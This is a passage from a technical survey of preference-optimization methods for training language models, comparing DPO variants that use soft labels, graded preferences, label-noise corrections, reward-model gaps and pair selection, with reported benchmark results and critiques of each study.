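Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, start from the same labels but use them differently. They replace the chosen response's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, with a weight of $q$ on the chosen one and $1-q$ on the rejected one. For the rejected response they swap the weights. In logarithms, the difference between the two averages is $2q-1$ times the original difference, so the loss becomes

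$$-\log\sigma\big((2q-1)\,m\big)$$

A label of 0.95 multiplies the margin by 0.9 inside the loss, and a label of 0.65 multiplies it by 0.3. At 0.5 the pair has no effect on training, whereas an ordinary soft label of 0.5 pulls the margin towards zero.

Despite the name "soft label", this loss has no finite target for any $q$ above 0.5. Early on it works like a weight, so strong preferences widen their margins faster. Later the order can reverse. A pair with a label of 0.65 needs a margin more than three times as wide as a fully certain pair to reach the same loss, so it keeps pulling long after a confident pair has almost stopped. The table repeats the simplified calculation used earlier for offsets, in which pairs don't influence one another and each margin grows in proportion to its pull:

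| Label | Soft label: some training | Soft label: ten times as much | Geometric: some training | Geometric: ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 9.3 |

In real training, pairs share parameters and runs usually stop early, so the reversal may never appear. But the loss itself doesn't make margins follow the labels.

It did produce better responses in Furuta and colleagues' tests. They trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and took soft labels from the larger PaLM 2-L by reading off the probability with which it named each response as the better one. On the original pairs in popular datasets, most of these labels were above 0.95, where a soft label hardly differs from an ordinary one. The researchers therefore made closer pairs by setting preferred responses against new ones from PaLM 2-L. The table shows how often the trained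 model's response beat one from PaLM 2-L:

| Task | DPO | Soft label | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday planning | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Planning, without labels of 0.8 or more | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Geometric averaging scored highest in every row, and the soft label scored below plain DPO in every row except the first. The same PaLM 2-L model supplied the labels, wrote the opposing responses and judged the results, so the scores mainly measure how well each method matched that model's preferences. Each score comes from a single training run.

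The soft label's poor results are surprising because the same models were the best on average at predicting which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. Furuta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing text. They illustrate it with a choice among 100 actions whose reward rises steadily from first to last, with training data clustered around the 20th and 70th actions. A model fitted with soft labels gave the highest probability to an action in the low-reward cluster, while DPO and geometric averaging moved probability to the high-reward actions.

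That example depends on how strongly the penalty holds the model to the data. The researchers combined the learned reward with the data distribution in a way that corresponds to a beta of 1, but an accurate reward with a lower beta would also favour the high-reward actions. In the language-model tests, they gave the soft-label version the same beta as DPO but tripled beta for geometric averaging on most tasks because that worked better. Training on a soft label stops widening the margin at a finite value, so it may need a lower beta than DPO to change the model as much. Some of the soft-label version's disadvantage could therefore come from the choice of beta.

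### When a large gap is not a sure choice

These methods assume that people are more likely to choose the better response when the difference in quality is larger. MMPO builds this assumption into its formula, and a developer who manually converts "much better" to a 95% probability makes it too. Geometric averaging avoids it only if $q$ comes from actual votes.

The two long proofs from the earlier example violate this assumption. An expert would grade the valid proof "much better", which gives a target margin of 2.94, but if only 55% of annotators pick it, their votes give a target of 0.20. The misspelt recipe has the opposite problem. Nearly everyone picks the clean copy, but its grade of "slightly better" would train the model as if a quarter of people preferred the copy with the mistake.

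Apple's later data suggest that such difficulty is common. In the follow-up report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), human graders preferred different responses on about 20–30% of the sampled data. These prompts were usually subjective, difficult or obscure, and graders also tended to disagree when they found the responses' helpfulness hard to assess. This disagreement reflects how hard the judgement is, and the gap in quality may be large or small.

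One solution is to define the grades as probabilities from the start. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. A soft label of 0.75 is then what the annotator reported. But the annotator is now forecasting how other people would vote, and nobody records how much better the response is. The expert asked about the two proofs, for example, would have to answer something close to "same".

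Liu and colleagues base their theory on a single assumption, that the labels are right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, the labels should average 0.8. If annotators can answer only "better" (1), "same" (0.5) or "worse" (0), they produce that average when 60% answer "better" and 40% answer "same". Liu and colleagues call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

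If annotators are a random sample of the population, the assumption holds for plain votes, but it may not hold for graded forecasts. An annotator who likes long answers may expect most people to like them, and averaging won't remove an error that many annotators share.

When the assumption holds, the average loss over unlimited data is the same for any set of grades. Finer grades help because they have less random variation, so a model needs fewer examples to learn the same rewards. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for reward models and for DPO, using a standard measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise.

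They tested only reward models, and with simulated annotators. A 27-billion-parameter reward model provided a "true" probability for each pair, and they drew coarser labels at random so that the averages came out right. Two small models trained on these labels had the following accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
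| Three levels, including "same" | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a "same" level. Going from three levels to five, which introduced "slightly better", added 0.8 points for one model and almost nothing for the other. The simulated labels satisfied the assumption by construction, so the test shows that accurate graded probabilities are useful, but not whether human grades are accurate in this sense.

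In a second test, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties changed the two models' RewardBench accuracy by less than 2 points but brought their probabilities much closer to those of the large model. For Gemma, the loss against those probabilities fell from 6.48 to 0.60. The ties barely affected which response got the higher reward, but they kept the gaps between rewards from becoming extreme.

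### Labels that are probably wrong

A soft label can also represent doubt about the annotator. If a developer knows that 10% of labels are wrong, they can treat every label as 90% likely to be right. This is called label smoothing, and its DPO version is known as conservative DPO. The target margin is 2.20 for a 10% error rate, 1.39 for 20% and 0.85 for 30%. Every pair gets the same target, so smoothing limits the margins without making them track strength.

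It also misstates the problem slightly. Suppose an annotator's true preference follows the Bradley-Terry model and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are then flipped. The probability of the recorded label is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$$

The exact method maximizes the logarithm of this expression. Smoothing instead averages the two logarithms, which penalizes a confident margin more heavily. Robust DPO adjusts the loss so that its average over random label flips equals the loss on clean labels.

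Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the single error rate with a separate reliability $w$ for each pair. The probability of the recorded label becomes

$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

When $w$ is 1, the method is plain DPO. At 0.5 the label carries no information, and at 0 the method reverses the label. Each pair has its own unknown $w$, so the data alone can't determine every value. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty for any $w$ below 1.

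Training starts with an ordinary DPO run. The method then divides each margin by a measure of the margins' spread and lowers the weight $w$ of pairs whose label the model strongly contradicts. With the settings used for the language model, a pair keeps full weight unless its margin points against its label by more than 0.85 standard deviations. At two standard deviations, $w$ falls to about 0.66 in the first round. The method then alternates between training with the new weights and updating them.

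For the main test, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A reward model compared the results with those of DPO on clean labels, so 50% means equally good:

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
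| Robust DPO | | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, even though the researchers gave it the true rate. Kim and colleagues' runs with a uniform soft label also did worse than DPO, so the finding isn't limited to one set-up. Reliability weights did much better, and their results didn't get worse as the errors increased.

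It is less clear that finding the wrong labels was the reason. With 10–30% of labels flipped, the method lowered the weight of only 30–31% of the flipped pairs, and also of 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO, which also uses margins to correct labels, spread its corrections almost evenly over flipped and correct pairs, yet matched the method's win rate. Both also beat DPO on the original labels. Errors already in UltraFeedback might explain that last result, but the benefit could also come from reducing the pressure to fit difficult pairs.

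One label per pair limits what any such method can detect, because when a preference is weak, an honest vote for the less preferred response looks just like a mistake. Luo and colleagues show that if flipped and correct labels are equally common and the true margin $m$ is known, the best possible guess about whether a label is flipped is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|m|})$. That is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Finding every flipped label among $n$ pairs takes margins of about $\log n$, or roughly 10 for a dataset of this size.

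Unlike the other methods, which use the label to set the margin, this one treats the margin as evidence about the label. This is reasonable for random errors, but if the model has learned that longer answers are better, the method may lower the weight of correct labels that favour a short answer. It may also lower the weight of labels from a minority who strongly and sincerely prefer something else. The language-model test used only random flips, so it covers neither case. In simulations with a simple linear model, Luo and colleagues also tied the errors to an irrelevant feature. Reliability weights then reduced the average relative error in the estimated preferences from 0.67 under DPO to 0.53, still far above the 0.17 that correct labels would have given. Low reliability also doesn't mean a weak preference, because a careless annotator can click the wrong button on a pair where one answer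 is far better.

### Predicting the grade itself

The methods so far turn a grade into a number before training. The ordinal regression of Afsharrad and colleagues instead predicts the grade itself, and learns the boundaries between grades along with the rewards. As before, a grade that covers differences from $a$ to $b$ has probability $\sigma(b-s) - \sigma(a-s)$, where $s$ is A's reward minus B's.

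Suppose that the boundaries are at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with matching negative ones, and that A leads by 1. The probabilities, each rounded to the nearest percent, are:

| Much worse | Worse | Slightly worse | Same | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 11% | 20% | 24% | 20% | 18% |

The loss sums the negative log probability of the annotator's grade over all pairs. A lead of 1 makes "slightly better" the most likely grade but still gives every other grade some probability, so one odd grade doesn't force a large change in the rewards.

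The method needs its penalty on large boundaries because scaling up the boundaries and rewards can raise a probability without the model learning anything new about the responses. For example, if "better" covers leads from 1 to 2, a pair with a lead of 1.5 has a 24% probability of "better". Multiplying the lead and both boundaries by ten raises that to 99%. In training runs, the boundaries and rewards kept growing without the penalty but settled with it.

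Afsharrad and colleagues report two quite different figures for how often the model comes within one grade of the right answer. Their introduction says about 85%, and their test results say 72.5%. The first comes from HelpSteer3 and the second from HelpSteer2:

| Data | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, validation pairs | about 55% | about 85% |
| HelpSteer2, 448 test pairs | 29.7% | 72.5% |
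| HelpSteer2, training pairs | 60.2% | 95.7% |

The drop between the last two lines of figures shows heavy overfitting on HelpSteer2. HelpSteer3 is several times larger, which may be why its model predicts unseen grades better.

For comparison, the researchers fitted boundaries to other reward models after training. On the HelpSteer2 test pairs, the offset model was then within one grade 48.7% of the time, the soft-label model 47.8% and the weighted model 37.1%. The offset model had reached 77.8% on its training pairs, so the fitting had worked, and its poor test result is more likely due to overfitting. Learning the boundaries during training still worked clearly better.

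On RewardBench, the ordinal model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for a model trained with the plain loss. This count is better evidence than the drop in average error size, from 3.83 to 0.50, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. But the plain-loss model ignored the grades, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of learned boundaries from the benefit of using grades at all. An error count of 282 in 2,985 questions would be an accuracy of 90.6%, well above the 84.3% that Afsharrad and colleagues report for the same kind of model. RewardBench's overall score averages four categories of different sizes, which could account for some of the difference.

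The benchmark scores depend heavily on which version of ordinal regression is used. The version behind the figures above has symmetric boundaries, so "better" and "worse" start at equal distances from zero. It beat all three of the offset, the weight and the soft label in 7 of 12 comparisons. A version with the same loss but independent boundaries on each side did so once. A third version, which adds a penalty for each boundary that a pair falls on the wrong side of, did so twice. On HelpSteer3 with the Zephyr base model, the three versions scored 76.4%, 68.5% and 67.4% on RewardBench. These scores are more spread out than those of the methods they were meant to replace.

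Afsharrad and colleagues moved every HelpSteer2 grade one step up or down at random, which never reverses which response is preferred. The model scored 84.6% on RewardBench, against 84.3% with the original grades. When they replaced half the grades with random ones, which often do reverse the preference, the score fell to 75.7%. The first result doesn't show that the grades are useless, because a model can average out small random shifts over many pairs. But it suggests that ranking accuracy depends mostly on the direction of the label and only loosely on its exact strength.

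Afsharrad and colleagues write out a DPO version, in which the implicit reward margin replaces the difference between the reward model's scores, but they leave testing it to future work. The scale would matter more in DPO, because the model can widen its margins only by moving further from the reference model. The penalty on the boundaries would then help determine how far the model moves, which beta largely controls in standard DPO.

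## Can a model supply the strength that annotators did not report?

Most preference datasets record only which response won, so a method that uses the strength of each preference has to estimate it. Researchers have estimated it from a separate reward model, from the margins of the model being trained, and from language models trained to predict how people's votes would split.

### Copying a reward model's gap

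The most literal way to make margins track strength is to train a reward model on the ordinary labels, freeze it, and train the language model until each margin equals the gap between the reward model's two scores. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, do this with a squared loss. If $g$ is the reward model's gap for a pair, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

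$$L(m) = \tfrac12 (m - g)^2$$

The slope of the loss is $m - g$, so the loss is lowest at $m = g$, a finite target for every pair. The sign of the gap gives the direction of preference, so the pairs don't need labels. The reward model can score all of them once, before training starts.

In the derivation of DPO, this is also the margin of a perfectly trained model. Fisch and colleagues prove that with sufficiently diverse pairs, the squared loss has the same solution as RLHF with the same reward model. Diversity matters because gaps that connect all the possible responses to a prompt determine every response's probability, since the probabilities must sum to one. With only two responses per prompt, likelihood displacement can still occur.

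As in RLHF, regularizing the reward model keeps the gaps between its rewards from growing without limit when labels are unanimous. Fisch and colleagues found that distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. The gain was clearest for a cautious version, which trains against the worst case across several plausible reward models.

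NVIDIA introduced a similar loss with its Nemotron-4 340B models. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the general form, which multiplies the reward model's gap by a constant $\eta$ and penalizes the distance between the result and the margin. The standard DPO and IPO losses are special cases in which every pair has the same gap, which is infinite for DPO and 0.5 for IPO.

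The distance can be the squared one above, but NVIDIA's original version converts the margin and the scaled gap into probabilities and compares those. Apart from a constant, this is the soft-label loss with $q = \sigma(\eta g)$, so it amounts to MMPO with a reward model's gap in place of a rating gap. Both distances have the same target but approach it differently:

| Scaled gap | Current margin | Push towards target, squared loss | Push towards target, probabilities |
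|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.04 |

When the margin and the reward model's gap both imply near-certainty, the probability version hardly distinguishes a margin of 3 from one of 6. The squared loss tracks large gaps more closely, so large errors in those gaps also affect it more.

### What the reward model can't pass on

A reward model trained on yes-or-no labels can infer strength only from how often similar responses win. Regression would therefore train the language model to reproduce the large gaps that Zhang and colleagues found on contested pairs. The same applies to ODPO when its offsets come from a reward model's scores.

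Regression can also discard the annotator's reported preference. If a person preferred A and the reward model scores B higher, the squared loss trains the language model towards B. Llama 2's reward model agreed with annotators on about 63% of unseen pairs, so reversals would be common if a reward model fitted its own training pairs no better than that. Some reversals would correct annotators' mistakes, but others would overrule sincere preferences.

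The estimate also depends on which reward model supplies it. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong et al., 2025) examined pairs built to have the largest possible gap under one strong reward model. The preference was often ambiguous under a second model with a similar RewardBench score.

### Margin-Adaptive DPO

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, uses a reward model's gaps but deliberately departs from them. The idea is that DPO learns too little from pairs with small gaps and overfits pairs with large ones. The method multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

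$$w = \frac{\sigma(c\,g)}{\sigma(g)}$$

where $c$ is above 1 for gaps smaller than a threshold and below 1 for larger gaps. If labels vary as randomly as the reward model implies, the target margin below the threshold is $c$ times the gap. Rho's scores improved as $c$ increased. With the strongest setting tested, a maximum $c$ of 4 and a threshold of 7, the formulas give these targets:

| Reward model's gap | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
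|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target margin | 4.0 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 7.0 | 9.0 |

A pair with a gap of 3 has a larger target than one with a gap of 9, so the targets no longer follow the order of the gaps. Damping large gaps has almost no effect, because the formula can lower a target by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69. This fits Rho's finding that a version with only the amplification did about as well as the full method.

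Rho tested the method by training a 270-million-parameter Gemma model to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from −3 to 3, and these scores, with random noise added, determined the winner of each pair. On the cleanest data, Margin-Adaptive DPO reached an average score of 2.23, against 1.62 for DPO and 0.35 for IPO. On the lowest-quality data the scores were 1.95, 1.48 and 0.10.

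The comparison is hard to interpret because every method used a beta of 0.1. Multiplying a target margin by four at that beta changes the model's odds as much as the original target would at a beta of 0.025. Plain DPO with a lower beta might therefore have closed much of the gap, but Rho didn't test one.

### Reading strength off the margin itself

A second group of methods needs no reward model because it treats the margin of the model in training as a sign of how reliable the pair is. In γ-PO, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, propose, each pair has its own offset $\gamma_i$. At each step, the method picks the offsets that minimize

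$$-\log\sigma(m_i - \gamma_i) + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform})$$

averaged over the pairs, where $p$ is each pair's share of the total offset. The first term favours small offsets, especially on pairs with small margins. At an offset of 1, it pushes the offset down with a force of 0.73 if the margin is 0, but only 0.05 if the margin is 4. The second term keeps the offsets from drifting far apart. The result is an S-shaped curve on which pairs with wider margins get larger offsets.

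β-DPO adjusts beta instead. As Rho describes it, the method computes the average lead of the chosen responses in each batch, measured in log-probability ratios before multiplying by beta. It then sets

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta\,\big(1 + a\,(\text{average lead} - h_0)\big)$$

where $a$ is a scaling factor and $h_0$ a threshold. It also filters each batch at random, favouring pairs whose lead is near the threshold over those far above or below it. A wide margin therefore makes β-DPO more cautious, whereas it makes γ-PO push harder.

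Rho objects that every pair in a batch shares one beta, and that the formula can make beta negative. With a base beta of 0.1 and an $a$ of 0.6, a batch whose average lead is 2 below the threshold gets a beta of −0.02, so the loss favours the rejected responses.

AlphaDPO, the SimPO variant mentioned earlier, also sets a separate offset for each pair, based on how far the model in training has moved from the reference model on that pair.

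All three methods are circular because they assess each pair using the quantity they are training. A margin depends on how easily the model can fit the pair as well as on how good the responses are. If a model learns early that longer answers tend to win, pairs in which the longer response was chosen get wide margins. γ-PO then gives those pairs larger offsets, which widen their margins further. The only human input to this loop is the original choice of winner.

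Despite the circularity, a strongly negative margin can still be evidence that a pair is mislabelled, as in the reliability weights of Luo and colleagues. Deng and colleagues found that implicit margins from a 1-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter model correlated strongly with each other. But these margins correlated only weakly with a reward model's gaps, and some pairs with large positive margins had strongly negative gaps. Implicit margins therefore seem to measure something stable that differs from what a reward model's gap measures.

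Sun and colleagues report gains for γ-PO on four models. The scores below average three measures, the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates (raw and adjusted for length) and Arena Hard. The "uniform correction" assumes the same label error rate for every pair:

| Model | DPO | Uniform correction | β-DPO | γ-PO with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.7 | 42.0 | 42.9 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
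| Gemma 2 9B | 64.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 45.7 |

γ-PO beat DPO every time, but on three of the four models the uniform correction came within 1.5 points of it. Only on Gemma was there a larger benefit from treating pairs differently.

It is also unclear whether γ-PO works by playing down unreliable labels. Sun and colleagues combined it with SimPO on Mistral, and the combination beat plain SimPO by 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 points with 10% of the labels flipped, and 1.6 points with 20% flipped. If the method's main benefit were protection from wrong labels, its lead should have grown as more labels were flipped.

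### Predicting how people would vote

A language model used as a judge normally picks one response as the winner. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train judges to estimate the share of a population that would prefer each response. A developer could use that share as a soft label, although Li and colleagues tested only the judges, not this use of their estimates.

They compared two ways of using about 50,000 votes. One was supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, with the vote share as the target. The other was reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one vote each. In reinforcement learning, the judge outputs a probability $p$ that the vote went to the second response and receives a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise.

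One vote per prompt is enough because this reward is highest, on average, when the judge's predicted probability matches the share of voters who prefer that response. If 80% of voters prefer the second response, a judge that always predicts 100% gets an average reward of 0.80, and one that predicts 80% gets 0.84. No single prompt shows a split vote, but the judge learns to predict the split from many similar prompts.

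| Judge (Gemma 2 9B) | Squared error from vote share | Agreement with majority | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for a probability | 0.126 | 77.7% | 0.118 |
| Untrained, confidence rescaled | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 |

Reinforcement learning gave the most accurate vote shares, though rescaling an untrained judge's confidence by one constant came close and had slightly lower calibration error. A squared error of 0.076 means a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, partly because ten votes give only a rough estimate of the true share. If 60% of people prefer a response and the judge predicts 88%, an error of that size raises the target margin from 0.41 to 1.99.

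Li and colleagues generated the votes in these experiments by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash with randomly chosen personas, rather than collecting them from people. They checked the trained Gemma judge against human judgement on 1,000 pairs that three experts had each labelled, but measured only how often it agreed with the majority. It agreed 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This shows that the Gemma judge is better than GPT-4 at picking the human favourite, but not that it can predict how far people would disagree. Even a perfect prediction of disagreement wouldn't show how strong people's preferences are.

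### Should large gaps or small gaps count for more?

γ-PO favours pairs with wide margins as more reliable. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* argues for small gaps because DPO's gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows, so a pair the model already separates has little left to teach. The method scores every pair with a Llama 3 model that has already had DPO training, keeps the 10% with the lowest implicit gaps, and trains a different model on them. The table shows the resulting AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for length:

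| Dataset | Lowest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data by about 1 point each time. On Skywork, a random tenth also beat the full dataset, so part of the gain there came from training on less data.

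"Lowest" here means most negative, not closest to zero. If the scoring model agrees with the labels on fewer than 90% of the pairs, every selected pair has a negative gap, meaning that it favours the rejected response. That is likely, given how often implicit rewards misrank chat pairs. The gradient argument covers only gaps of zero or more, and the paper itself calls negative gaps undesirable.

Deng and colleagues found that such pairs do serious harm. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs at a time, selected either by a reward model's gap or by the implicit gap of a small DPO-trained model. GPT-4 judged the results:

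| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest reward model gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward model gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative reward model gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
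| Both gaps large | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with large gaps usually did better than pairs with gaps near zero. The one exception was on summaries, where pairs with large implicit gaps did worse than a random sample. Requiring both kinds of gap to be large was the only selection rule that did well on all three datasets.

The two papers' results on UltraFeedback are hard to reconcile. Training on the pairs with the lowest implicit gaps matched training on the full dataset in one paper, but gave very poor results in Deng and colleagues' experiments. Deng and colleagues used a more extreme subset, roughly the lowest 3%, which may contain more mislabelled pairs. They also measured the gaps with a weaker model, trained on only 2,000 pairs. Neither paper tests whether these differences explain the conflicting results.

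Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, propose scoring each pair by the size of the reward model's gap between the two responses minus the size of the language model's current implicit gap. A pair with a large reward gap scores highly only if the language model hasn't yet learned to separate the responses, and a pair with two small gaps scores low.

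The method takes the absolute value of both gaps to guard against errors in the reward model. In one pair from a public dataset, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 above the right one, while the language model favoured the right answer by 5.5. With signs kept, the shortfall would be 11.7, nearly seven times the average for signed gaps, and the pair would rank among the most useful. With absolute values, the shortfall is 0.7, below the average of 1.3. But the same rule also discards pairs on which the reward model is right and the language model favours the wrong answer by a wide margin.

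Training on the top 40% of pairs by this score beat training on a random 40%. For the two models tested, the lead was 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena Hard. Selecting pairs by this score also beat selecting them by either gap alone.

These results support the shortfall idea only loosely. Because DPO's margins are all zero before training, Huang and colleagues used SimPO's average log-probability per token. Their "current" gap therefore shows which response is already more likely under the model, not how far training has moved the model. They also had to tune a constant to put the two gaps on the same scale.

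Selecting pairs by their shortfall doesn't make margins track strength either, because the usual losses keep widening the margin of every selected pair. The squared loss of Fisch and colleagues uses the shortfall directly as its slope, so a pair with a large gap has a strong influence while its margin is below that gap and none once the margin reaches it.

In the experiments on γ-PO and in those of Huang and colleagues, a reward model also determined which response in each pair was preferred, so no person had reported the strength or even the direction of those preferences.

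## Do models trained on preference strength give better responses?

Most tests of strength-based methods report how good the trained model's responses are, but not whether its margins followed preference strength. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues measured both in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025). They also tested a new way to learn about strength, by asking an annotator which of two preferences is stronger. Khorasani and colleagues later compared a wider range of methods on pairs that people had graded.

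### Comparing one preference with another

An annotator who can't decide between "better" and "much better" may still be able to say that response A beats B by more than C beats D, even when the two pairs answer different prompts. Chittepu and colleagues call this judgement a preference over preferences, or PoP. The idea comes from MACBETH, a 1990s decision-analysis method that builds a scale of value by having people compare differences between options. Davidson and Marschak had earlier tried to infer the same comparisons from how often people choose one option over another.

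With PoP labels, nobody has to decide how many units of implicit reward "much better" is worth. The training method, DPO-PoP, uses the weaker pair's current margin as the stronger pair's offset:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}} - \text{clip}(\bar m_{\text{weak}})\big)$$

The bar over the weaker pair's margin means that a slowly updated copy of the model computes it, which keeps the offset from changing abruptly between steps. Training treats the offset as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by shrinking or reversing the weaker pair's margin. The offset is clipped to between 0 and 10 because, without a limit, the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode.

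Suppose the stronger pair has a margin of 1 and the weaker pair 0.6. Using 0.6 as the offset raises the stronger pair's gradient weight from 0.27 to 0.40. The loss directly trains a pair only in comparisons where that pair is the stronger one.

The choice of comparisons therefore determines how much training each pair gets. Chittepu and colleagues tried two schemes, usually with twice as many comparisons as pairs. In random sampling, they drew two pairs at random and labelled which was stronger. Each pair then appears in four comparisons on average. A pair stronger than 90% of the others is trained on about 3.6 times, and one stronger than only 10% about 0.4 times, so this scheme weights pairs by strength in addition to giving them offsets. In iterative sampling, they matched every pair with two weaker ones, which gives all pairs about the same amount of training.

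### Tracking and response quality on UltraFeedback

In their main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, where language models had rated every response. They treated the gap between a pair's two ratings as the true strength of the preference and derived the PoP labels from it. They compared DPO-PoP with plain DPO and three other methods: one used a constant offset of 1, one set the offset equal to the rating gap, and one weighted the loss by the rating gap.

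The table gives averages over six training runs. The correlation is between margins and rating gaps on unseen pairs. The win rates against plain DPO are based on scores from UltraRM, a reward model. The last column is the AlpacaEval 2 win rate adjusted for length.

| Method | Correlation with rating gap | Pairs ranked correctly | Win rate over DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.29 | 71% | | 11.7% |
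| Offset of 1 for every pair | 0.29 | 71% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Rated offsets | 0.34 | 72% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Rated weights | 0.34 | 72% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 0.24 | 80% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 0.36 | 71% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Strength information made margins follow the ratings only slightly more closely. A linear relationship with the rating gaps accounts for about 9% of the variation in margins (the squared correlation) with plain DPO, which uses only yes-or-no labels, and about 13% with the best method.

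Models that tracked preference strength equally well could differ widely in quality. Rated offsets and rated weights had the same correlation, but models trained with the offsets won 61.3% of comparisons and those trained with the weights won 53.7%. The constant offset, which contains no information about strength, did slightly better than the weights without improving the tracking. On AlpacaEval 2, only the random version of DPO-PoP scored clearly higher than plain DPO.

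UltraRM isn't an independent judge, because its developers trained it on UltraFeedback, the source of the offsets. It agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 69% of the 512 prompts that Chittepu and colleagues checked. One sample prompt asked for popular street food vendors in Austin, Texas. UltraRM gave 5.7 to a list from DPO-PoP that called La Condesa a colourful cart specializing in seafood, and −2.2 to a list from the weighted model that called it a trendy Mexican restaurant. At most one description can be right, and a high reward-model score doesn't show whether either is.

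Results for Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. The correlation was 0.32 for plain DPO, 0.38 for rated offsets and 0.40 for random DPO-PoP. Rated offsets won 59% of comparisons against plain DPO, and random DPO-PoP won 63%.

### Ranking more pairs correctly but writing worse responses

Iterative DPO-PoP ranked 80% of unseen pairs correctly, about 9 percentage points more than the random version, but its responses won less often. It was more accurate on weak preferences but less accurate on strong ones. Accuracy counts every pair equally, so a model can raise its score by learning many trivial preferences while getting a few important ones wrong. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the iterative version overfitted to noise in the weak preferences.

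The iterative model's margins also ranked preferences by strength better than the table implies. The table uses Pearson correlation, which measures how close a relationship is to a straight line. On Spearman correlation, which uses only the order, the iterative model scored 0.366 and the random one 0.369. The iterative model therefore ranked preferences nearly as well as the random one but got their relative strengths wrong.

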